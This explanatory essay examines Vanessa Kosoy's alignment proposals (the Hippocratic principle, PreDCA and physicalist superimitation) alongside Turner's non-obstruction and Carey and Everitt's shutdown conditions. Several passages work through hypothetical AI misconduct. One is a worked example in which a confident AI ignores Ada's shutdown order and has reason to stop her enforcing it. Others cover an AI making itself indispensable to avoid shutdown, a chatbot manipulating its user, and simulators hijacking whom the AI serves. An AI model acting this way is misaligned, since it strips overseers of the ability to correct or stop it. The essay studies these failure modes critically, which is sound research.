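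Kosoy replied that the AI's advantage could come from information and actions that the user lacks. Someone who knows that a computer chose a move by searching every possible continuation can trust the move without understanding why it works. Steiner thought this was a better model of people than one in which they are simply bad at searching, but he still wouldn't want an AI to use it to infer his values.

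She also described how HTDL might play chess. In each cycle, the AI steers towards a position that the user considers good but would need luck to reach alone. Over a whole game, it would play much better than the user, but not as well as a program free to play any move. Kosoy conceded that such an AI might not be competitive with an unconstrained, unaligned one, but said it "might be good enough". This is a serious concession because she wants AI to protect people from such rivals.

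Steiner was also worried about repeating quantilization. He imagined an AI with a strong goal of turning off the stars to save energy until the universe is colder. If people forbid frightening plans, it could still reach that goal through a series of steps that frighten no one. Kosoy said he had misunderstood the method. In each manoeuvre, the AI aims only for a good report when it ends, so it does not work towards a distant goal. Steiner accepted this but noted that it relies heavily on the reports.

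The arithmetic supports his caution. Suppose a plan has three stages, and the user has a one-in-ten chance of taking each. The user would complete the plan one time in a thousand, but an AI that always chooses from the best-rated tenth of what the user might do could complete it every time. HTDL can therefore achieve more than its user, but many small steps can also lead to an outcome the user would almost never have reached. Only the reports along the way would show whether that outcome was good.

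Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, asked whether the AI was limited to actions the user might take. Kosoy answered that this was obviously limiting, but was "the price of safety". Even if the user had a tiny chance of taking every action, some sequences of actions would be too unlikely for quantilization to choose. She added that HTDL only shows that an AI can satisfy the principle and still be useful. The principle allows any strategy that satisfies the constraint, and an AI might find better ones if it could also assume that its user is roughly rational.

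### Non-obstruction

Alex Turner, who also works on alignment, had proposed a related idea in 2020. He called an AI non-obstructive for a set of goals S if turning it on does not make a person less able to achieve any of them. For every goal P in S,

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off),

where V_P is how well the person can expect to do at P by following their best plan for it, with the AI on or off.

Turner thought the real benefit of corrigibility was that it helps leave people able to pursue many different goals, which matters because designers do not know exactly what people want. Letting people correct an AI is one way to do this, but a corrigible AI could still obstruct people if it acted too fast for them to correct. An AI could also leave people free to run their own lives without ever letting them modify it.

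In January 2022 Turner told Kosoy that her principle resembled his idea of non-obstruction, except that hers used the person's beliefs. She agreed that the two were somewhat similar. A Hippocratic AI, she wrote, would have to be "continuously non-obstructive" for all the goals and prior beliefs that the user could plausibly have, given what the AI knows. By "continuously" she meant that one could compare leaving the AI on with turning it off, and do so at any moment. Turner's basic definition uses this comparison only at the start, though he noted that non-obstruction should hold afterwards too.

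In Kosoy's version, the AI must protect every goal that, as far as it knows, its user might have. If it is unsure whether the user wants to keep a forest or farm the land, it has to leave both possible. Once it has ruled out that the user wants the forest, it may clear the trees. The AI can therefore do more as it learns, but if it wrongly rules out the user's real goal, that goal is no longer protected.

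Both ideas also give weak guarantees to people who are already in trouble. Turner acknowledged that if another AI were about to kill everyone, an AI that killed them first would count as non-obstructive. Likewise, a user who is almost certain to fail alone gains little from a guarantee that the AI will do no worse. But Kosoy's AI also maximizes the user's expected utility within that constraint, which gives it another reason to help.

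Carey and Everitt later made non-obstruction precise for an AI that a person can ask to shut down, using two conditions called obedience and vigilance. The AI is obedient if it shuts down whenever the person asks. The person is vigilant if they ask whenever, given what they know, shutting the AI down looks better than letting it continue. They proved that an AI is obedient and keeps the person vigilant exactly when it is non-obstructive under every change in the person's preferences and behaviour that preserves vigilance.

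They also showed that acting on a person's values is not enough. In their example, a chatbot manipulates a user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the user really wants, and does the opposite of what the user said. It stops when it should, but it would obstruct a user who simply wanted it to obey.

However, an AI can satisfy non-obstruction and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, since even a vigilant person will leave it on if switching it off would be disastrous. Carey and Everitt close this loophole by adding a condition called caution, which requires that shutting the AI down not leave the person below an acceptable level of well-being. Nayebi later added vigilance and caution as assumptions in his own design.

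The loophole also affects Kosoy's continuous comparison, since leaving an indispensable AI on will always look better than turning it off. Her formula still compares the AI with a user who worked alone from the beginning. This limits how much harm the AI can do while becoming indispensable, but it does not stop a user from becoming dependent on an AI that has so far been helpful.

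## Would an AI that detects and assists its user still defer to that user?

An AI that follows HTDL stays close to what its user might do anyway. In 2022 Kosoy outlined a less restricted AI called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). It would work out which people could have prevented its existence, infer their goals and pursue them. She acknowledged that it would eventually defer to those people only as far as their goals required.

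PreDCA also tries to specify whose values the AI should learn, which designers of value learning usually do by hand. If they attach sensors to a person's muscles and train the AI to serve whoever moves those muscles, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that the AI might learn to serve the sensors instead. The designers would also have to decide whether the person's actions are muscle movements or signals in the brain, and the sensors would never show what the person would do in situations that haven't come up. Kosoy wants to define the user mathematically, inside the AI's model of the universe, so that sensor readings are only evidence about the user.

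### Finding agents in a model of the universe

The definition relies on a theory that Kosoy and Appel published in 2021 in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. "Infra-Bayesian" refers to an extension of probability theory for agents that cannot settle on a single probability and so work with a set of them. "Physicalism" means that the AI does not treat its own viewpoint as special. Its hypotheses describe the whole universe, including the AI, not just what the AI will see next.

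Each hypothesis covers both physical states and the results of computations. An operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe is running. For example, if a hypothesis describes a working pocket calculator, the transform should find a multiplication program there, whether the calculator uses chips or gears. A person's mind would also count as a program.

The AI must then decide which programs are agents and what they want. This is hard because any behaviour is perfect for someone whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had argued from this kind of example that behaviour alone cannot reveal a goal. Kosoy proposes preferring explanations that are short as well as accurate. A list that rewards a chess player for each move they made fits perfectly, but it is as long as the record of the moves. "Wants to win" is much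 shorter and fits almost as well. No short goal explains what a rock does, so the rock is not an agent.

Kosoy hoped to prove that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its goal almost uniquely, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* presented this as a conjecture. According to a later correction, the conjecture is false as stated, but other versions might be true. People are far from ideal agents, so inferring their goals is even harder. An AI could therefore identify the right person and still get that person's goals wrong.

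### Who counts as the user?

The AI first looks for its precursors. Under a given hypothesis, an agent H is a precursor if H could have followed a policy under which the AI's program would never have run. For example, an engineer who could have cancelled the project is a precursor, and so is an electrician who could have cut the power before anyone switched the AI on.

The definition of precursors has a technical gap. If the engineer is certain to have built the AI under a given hypothesis, then supposing that she didn't build it contradicts that hypothesis, and the calculation has no useful result. Kosoy suggested also checking slightly vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the engineer's choice open. She listed possible "major conceptual holes" in the definition among her main concerns about PreDCA.

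Kosoy's AI would then sort precursors into benign, malign and irrelevant, and discard every hypothesis that contains a malign one. It needs this step because it cannot rule out that it is inside a simulation whose makers control what it sees. Those makers would be precursors, since they could have chosen not to run the simulation, and an AI that believed in them might serve them instead of people. Humans should be classified as benign, and animals and earlier AIs as irrelevant. Kosoy thought a rough model of the human brain and knowledge of other AIs might help with the sorting, but she had no concrete plan for building the classifier.

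In the assistance step, the AI acts on a combination of the goals of the human precursors in the remaining hypotheses, so it has to put those goals on a common scale. Suppose it gives 99 per cent probability to a world where it serves its real user and 1 per cent to one where it serves a simulator that the classifier missed. If a plan would lose the user 5 units and gain the simulator 1,000, its expected value is 5.05 units, so the AI would carry it out. If no plan can be worth more than 1 unit to anyone, the AI would sacrifice the user's interests to the simulator's only when the user loses about 0.01 units or less. Kosoy proposed either rescaling the goals in this way or holding a vote weighted by each hypothesis's probability.

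The basic version could end up serving any human who ever lived, and perhaps some of their evolutionary ancestors, because many people could have prevented the AI from existing. Kosoy therefore added a way to identify the user as the precursor with the closest causal connection to the AI. This is the precursor who, after the AI starts, could soonest be affected by it and affect it in return.

She measures each half of the trip by imagining that one agent acts at random and calculating how much the other's observations reveal about the action, a quantity called mutual information. If the AI displays one of 16 symbols at random, a person who sees the screen clearly learns all 4 bits. Someone who glimpses it through a window and can tell only which half of the list the symbol came from learns 1 bit. The AI sees the user less completely, because no camera records every nerve signal. Kosoy suggested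 setting a time limit so short that only the user should be able to complete the round trip, then choosing the agent with the strongest connection.

Suppose Ada starts the AI and sits at its terminal, while Ben runs the power station that supplies the building. A month later, the AI has manipulated Ada into caring only about the AI's expansion.

| Person | Could this person have prevented the AI? | Round trip | Does the AI serve this person's goals? |
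|---|---|---|---|
| Ada at the start | Yes | Seconds | Yes |
| Ben | Yes, by cutting the power | Days or more | Only in the basic version |
| Ada after the manipulation | No, because the AI's own actions produced her new goals | Seconds | No |

The AI gains nothing by manipulating Ada, because it would still serve the goals she had at the start. The same rule prevents it from creating a more easily satisfied agent and treating that agent as its user. The manipulated Ada and the created agent would each exist only because of what the AI did, so neither can be a precursor.

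This protection makes the AI harder to correct. Ada might change her mind for good reasons after a month of working with the AI, and the AI would judge her new instructions by her earlier goals. Kosoy's approach allows for some such changes, because the AI tries to infer how the earlier Ada would respond in every situation, including ones where she has learned more. But the AI, not Ada, would then decide whether she had changed her mind through learning or manipulation.

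Causal closeness also doesn't show who has authority over the AI. If a thief starts the AI in an empty room, the thief becomes its user. If the company that built the AI then orders a shutdown from across town, the order affects what the AI does only insofar as it bears on the user's goals.

### Inherent incorrigibility

Kosoy listed "inherent 'incorrigibility'" as one of PreDCA's weaknesses. Once the AI is confident enough that it has correctly detected and classified its precursors, it will defer to its users only as far as the goals it has inferred require. This is close to MIRI's problem of fully updated deference, except that the AI must also become confident about whom it serves.

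Suppose Ada has the AI build flood defences and then orders it to shut down. Early on, the AI thinks she is equally likely to have noticed a serious flaw or to have misunderstood the plan. Carrying on is worth −20 to her in the first case and 10 in the second, or −5 on average. Stopping is worth 0, so the AI stops.

Later the AI is 99 per cent sure that Ada has misunderstood, and carrying on is worth 9.7. Whether it stops now depends on how much Ada cares about being obeyed. If the AI infers that disobeying her would do her 4 units of harm, carrying on is still worth 5.7, so it ignores the order and has a reason to prevent her from enforcing it. If the harm would be 12 units, carrying on is worth −2.3 and the AI stops.

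The AI would therefore obey a user who cares enough about control, as long as it correctly inferred how much she cares. If Ada's true loss from being overridden is 12 and the AI has settled on 4, it will override her when she most wants it to stop. Her protests are evidence against its estimate, but an AI that is already confident may attribute them to the same misunderstanding on her part. An independent shutdown mechanism is meant for such errors, and PreDCA does not include one.

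Kosoy qualified her admission in two ways. First, she thought corrigibility so underspecified that she was not sure it is "solved (rather than dissolved) even in the Book". The Book is the mathematician Paul Erdős's name for an imagined book in which God keeps the best proof of every theorem. To dissolve a problem is to show that the question was badly posed. Kosoy meant that even a perfect theory of AI might not solve corrigibility, because it might show that there was no single problem to solve. She had argued in 2021 that the term has no definite meaning until someone says which flaws the AI is free of.

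Even if Kosoy is right about the general concept, Ada still has a problem. She wants a particular machine to stop, and whether it will stop is a clear question. A better theory might remove her need for a shutdown order by guaranteeing that the AI infers her goals correctly, but Kosoy did not have that guarantee.

Her second qualification was that sufficiently powerful interpretability tools, which let people examine what an AI has learned, could reduce the concern. Developers could check whom the AI has identified as its user and what it has inferred that person wants. They would need to do this before the AI became confident and capable enough to resist correction. Kosoy did not describe such tools for PreDCA, but wrote that researchers should think more about how to achieve interpretability for it.

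She also suggested combining PreDCA with the Hippocratic principle, to prevent catastrophic mistakes the AI might make out of ignorance. In her terms, this would take the AI from intent alignment, where it tries to do what the user wants, to impact alignment, where its actions are good for the user. An AI might know that Ada wants her town protected from floods and still drain a reservoir without realizing that the town drinks from it. The principle would stop the AI from draining the reservoir until it was confident that doing so was harmless by Ada's own beliefs.

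That caution fades as the AI learns, so it would change little in the later stage of the flood example. And if the AI has confidently identified the wrong user, the principle would protect the wrong person.

### Could the AI serve the wrong person?

In *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* (2022), the alignment researcher Martín Soto described the proposal as "betting everything on a specific mathematical formalization" of some instructions, which he saw as a fundamental difference from most other alignment proposals. Getting this formalization right matters more given the incorrigibility Kosoy admitted, because developers may be unable to fix a faulty definition of "user" once a confident AI is acting on it.

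In the discussion that followed, Soto asked whether simulators could trick the AI into taking them for its user by designing a simulated world where they had a tighter causal connection to the AI than the real user did, or where the real user fell outside the limit for counting as a user. Kosoy replied that a simulation has to match everything the AI can observe, or the AI will reject the hypothesis that it is in that simulation. The simulation must therefore reproduce the user and the AI responding to each other, which keeps their connection as tight as it is in reality.

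Soto pointed out that the AI never knows every detail of its surroundings, so simulators could make tiny changes where it is uncertain. For example, they could change parts of the user's brain so that signals took slightly longer to arrive. Kosoy answered that a slight delay would still leave the user inside the limit, and Soto accepted this.

She was more concerned that the simulation might contain only a crude copy of the user, good enough to fool the AI but too simple to register as an agent. The AI would then find no human user in that world, and someone else could take the role. She thought the theory might need a definition of "coarse-grained agent" so that crude copies could count too. The problem would disappear if any copy good enough to fool the AI had to be a real agent with similar goals, but she did not know whether this was true.

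Soto also doubted that any training procedure could remove all such attacks from such a vast space of hypotheses. Kosoy drew on cryptography in her reply, much as she had in her answer to Byrnes, and said she hoped to gradually turn her informal arguments into a theorem or a well-supported conjecture.

The theorem she had in mind concerns agreement between physicalist agents. She expects two such agents to reach similar beliefs if they live in the same universe, start with similar assumptions and share most of their evidence. For example, if someone simulates Alice's surroundings while she watches Bob closely, the simulation must include Bob too, so he has as much reason as Alice to think he is in it. If the AI and its user agree in this way, the AI cannot come to believe in a strange master unless the user has grounds to believe the same thing. PreDCA might then need no filter for malign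 hypotheses.

Kosoy noted a possible circularity, because the theorem might require the two agents to have similar goals from the start, but the AI is supposed to get its goals from the user. It is also unclear whether people are physicalist agents in the theorem's sense.

Another reader worried about smaller errors, in which the AI finds the right human but models them slightly wrong, enough to change what it does. The reader suspected that a practical AI would use shortcuts to update its beliefs, and that hidden agents could exploit those shortcuts. Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm that mathematicians had proved, or at least conjectured, to reach the correct hypothesis with high probability. The reader accepted this, but Kosoy's answer makes PreDCA's safety depend on an algorithm that nobody has yet found.

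### From PreDCA to a sovereign

In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called PreDCA the most promising direction she knew for solving alignment. By 2023 she had revised it and renamed it physicalist superimitation, or PSI. Superimitation means pursuing the same goals as another agent, but much more effectively. In the simplest version, described in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the AI does the following for each hypothesis:

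1. It identifies all the agents.
2. It picks out the user, and discards the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
3. It infers the user's goals.

It then chooses the policy with the highest expected value, where the policy's value under each hypothesis is its value to that hypothesis's user. There is no longer a separate test for malign precursors, and the agreement conjecture serves much of the same purpose.

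In Kosoy's example, the AI starts up in a room with its user, who can read everything on its screen and has a camera pointed at them. She warned that designers would have to make sure the room contained no other agents, or risk "the AI version of 'The Fly'", a reference to the film in which a scientist fails to notice an insect in his teleporter and merges with it. PSI imitates the user only as they were before the AI began to influence them, so it keeps PreDCA's protection against manipulation.

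Kosoy also stated what she wanted to prove about PSI. An AI is aligned if it approximately maximizes

E_ζ[U],

where U is the user's utility function and ζ stands for the user's own beliefs. She argued that a rational user who is choosing which AI to run should choose one that meets this criterion. The AI can still do better than the user, because it starts from the same beliefs but can gather more evidence and compute faster.

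She said this criterion formalizes alignment, not corrigibility. Corrigibility seemed to her "a not especially natural concept", which made it especially hard to formalize and therefore to implement. She was relatively pessimistic about approaches based on it, though she thought weak versions such as the Hippocratic principle might be feasible.

Kosoy's argument for the criterion is hard to fault if the user knows that the AI meets it. But a user who thinks the proof might rest on a false assumption has a reason to prefer an AI that also stops when told, even if it performs somewhat worse. She would have to reply that the theory can make this doubt small enough, or that nobody can specify the stopping behaviour more reliably than the goals.

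In April 2024 she went further and said aligning a sovereign is easier than aligning a restricted AI. This fits her description of PSI, which places no limits on the AI's knowledge, methods or size of impact, so its designers would not have to define any. She also said she would want a detailed mathematical theory as evidence that a sovereign was aligned, and that its builders should commit publicly to limits on its conduct. A public commitment would let others judge the project before the builders switched the AI on, but it would not give anyone a way to correct the AI afterwards unless the limits included one.

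The theory is still far from providing such evidence. One serious obstacle was the monotonicity requirement, under which a physicalist agent could not object to the universe running additional computations. A user might be horrified by a program that simulates suffering, but PSI would have ignored that part of the user's values. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2025) removes the requirement with new definitions, and Kosoy thinks the solution seems satisfactory. She has since renamed PSI "computational superimitation".

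In 2023 Kosoy described the protocol as an informal model. She planned to turn it into a rigorous toy model and then a more realistic one, but mostly after the general theory of agents was much further along. Since then she has worked on the theory first, publishing on ambiguous online learning, where a learner may give several predictions at once, and lecturing on statistical learning theory.
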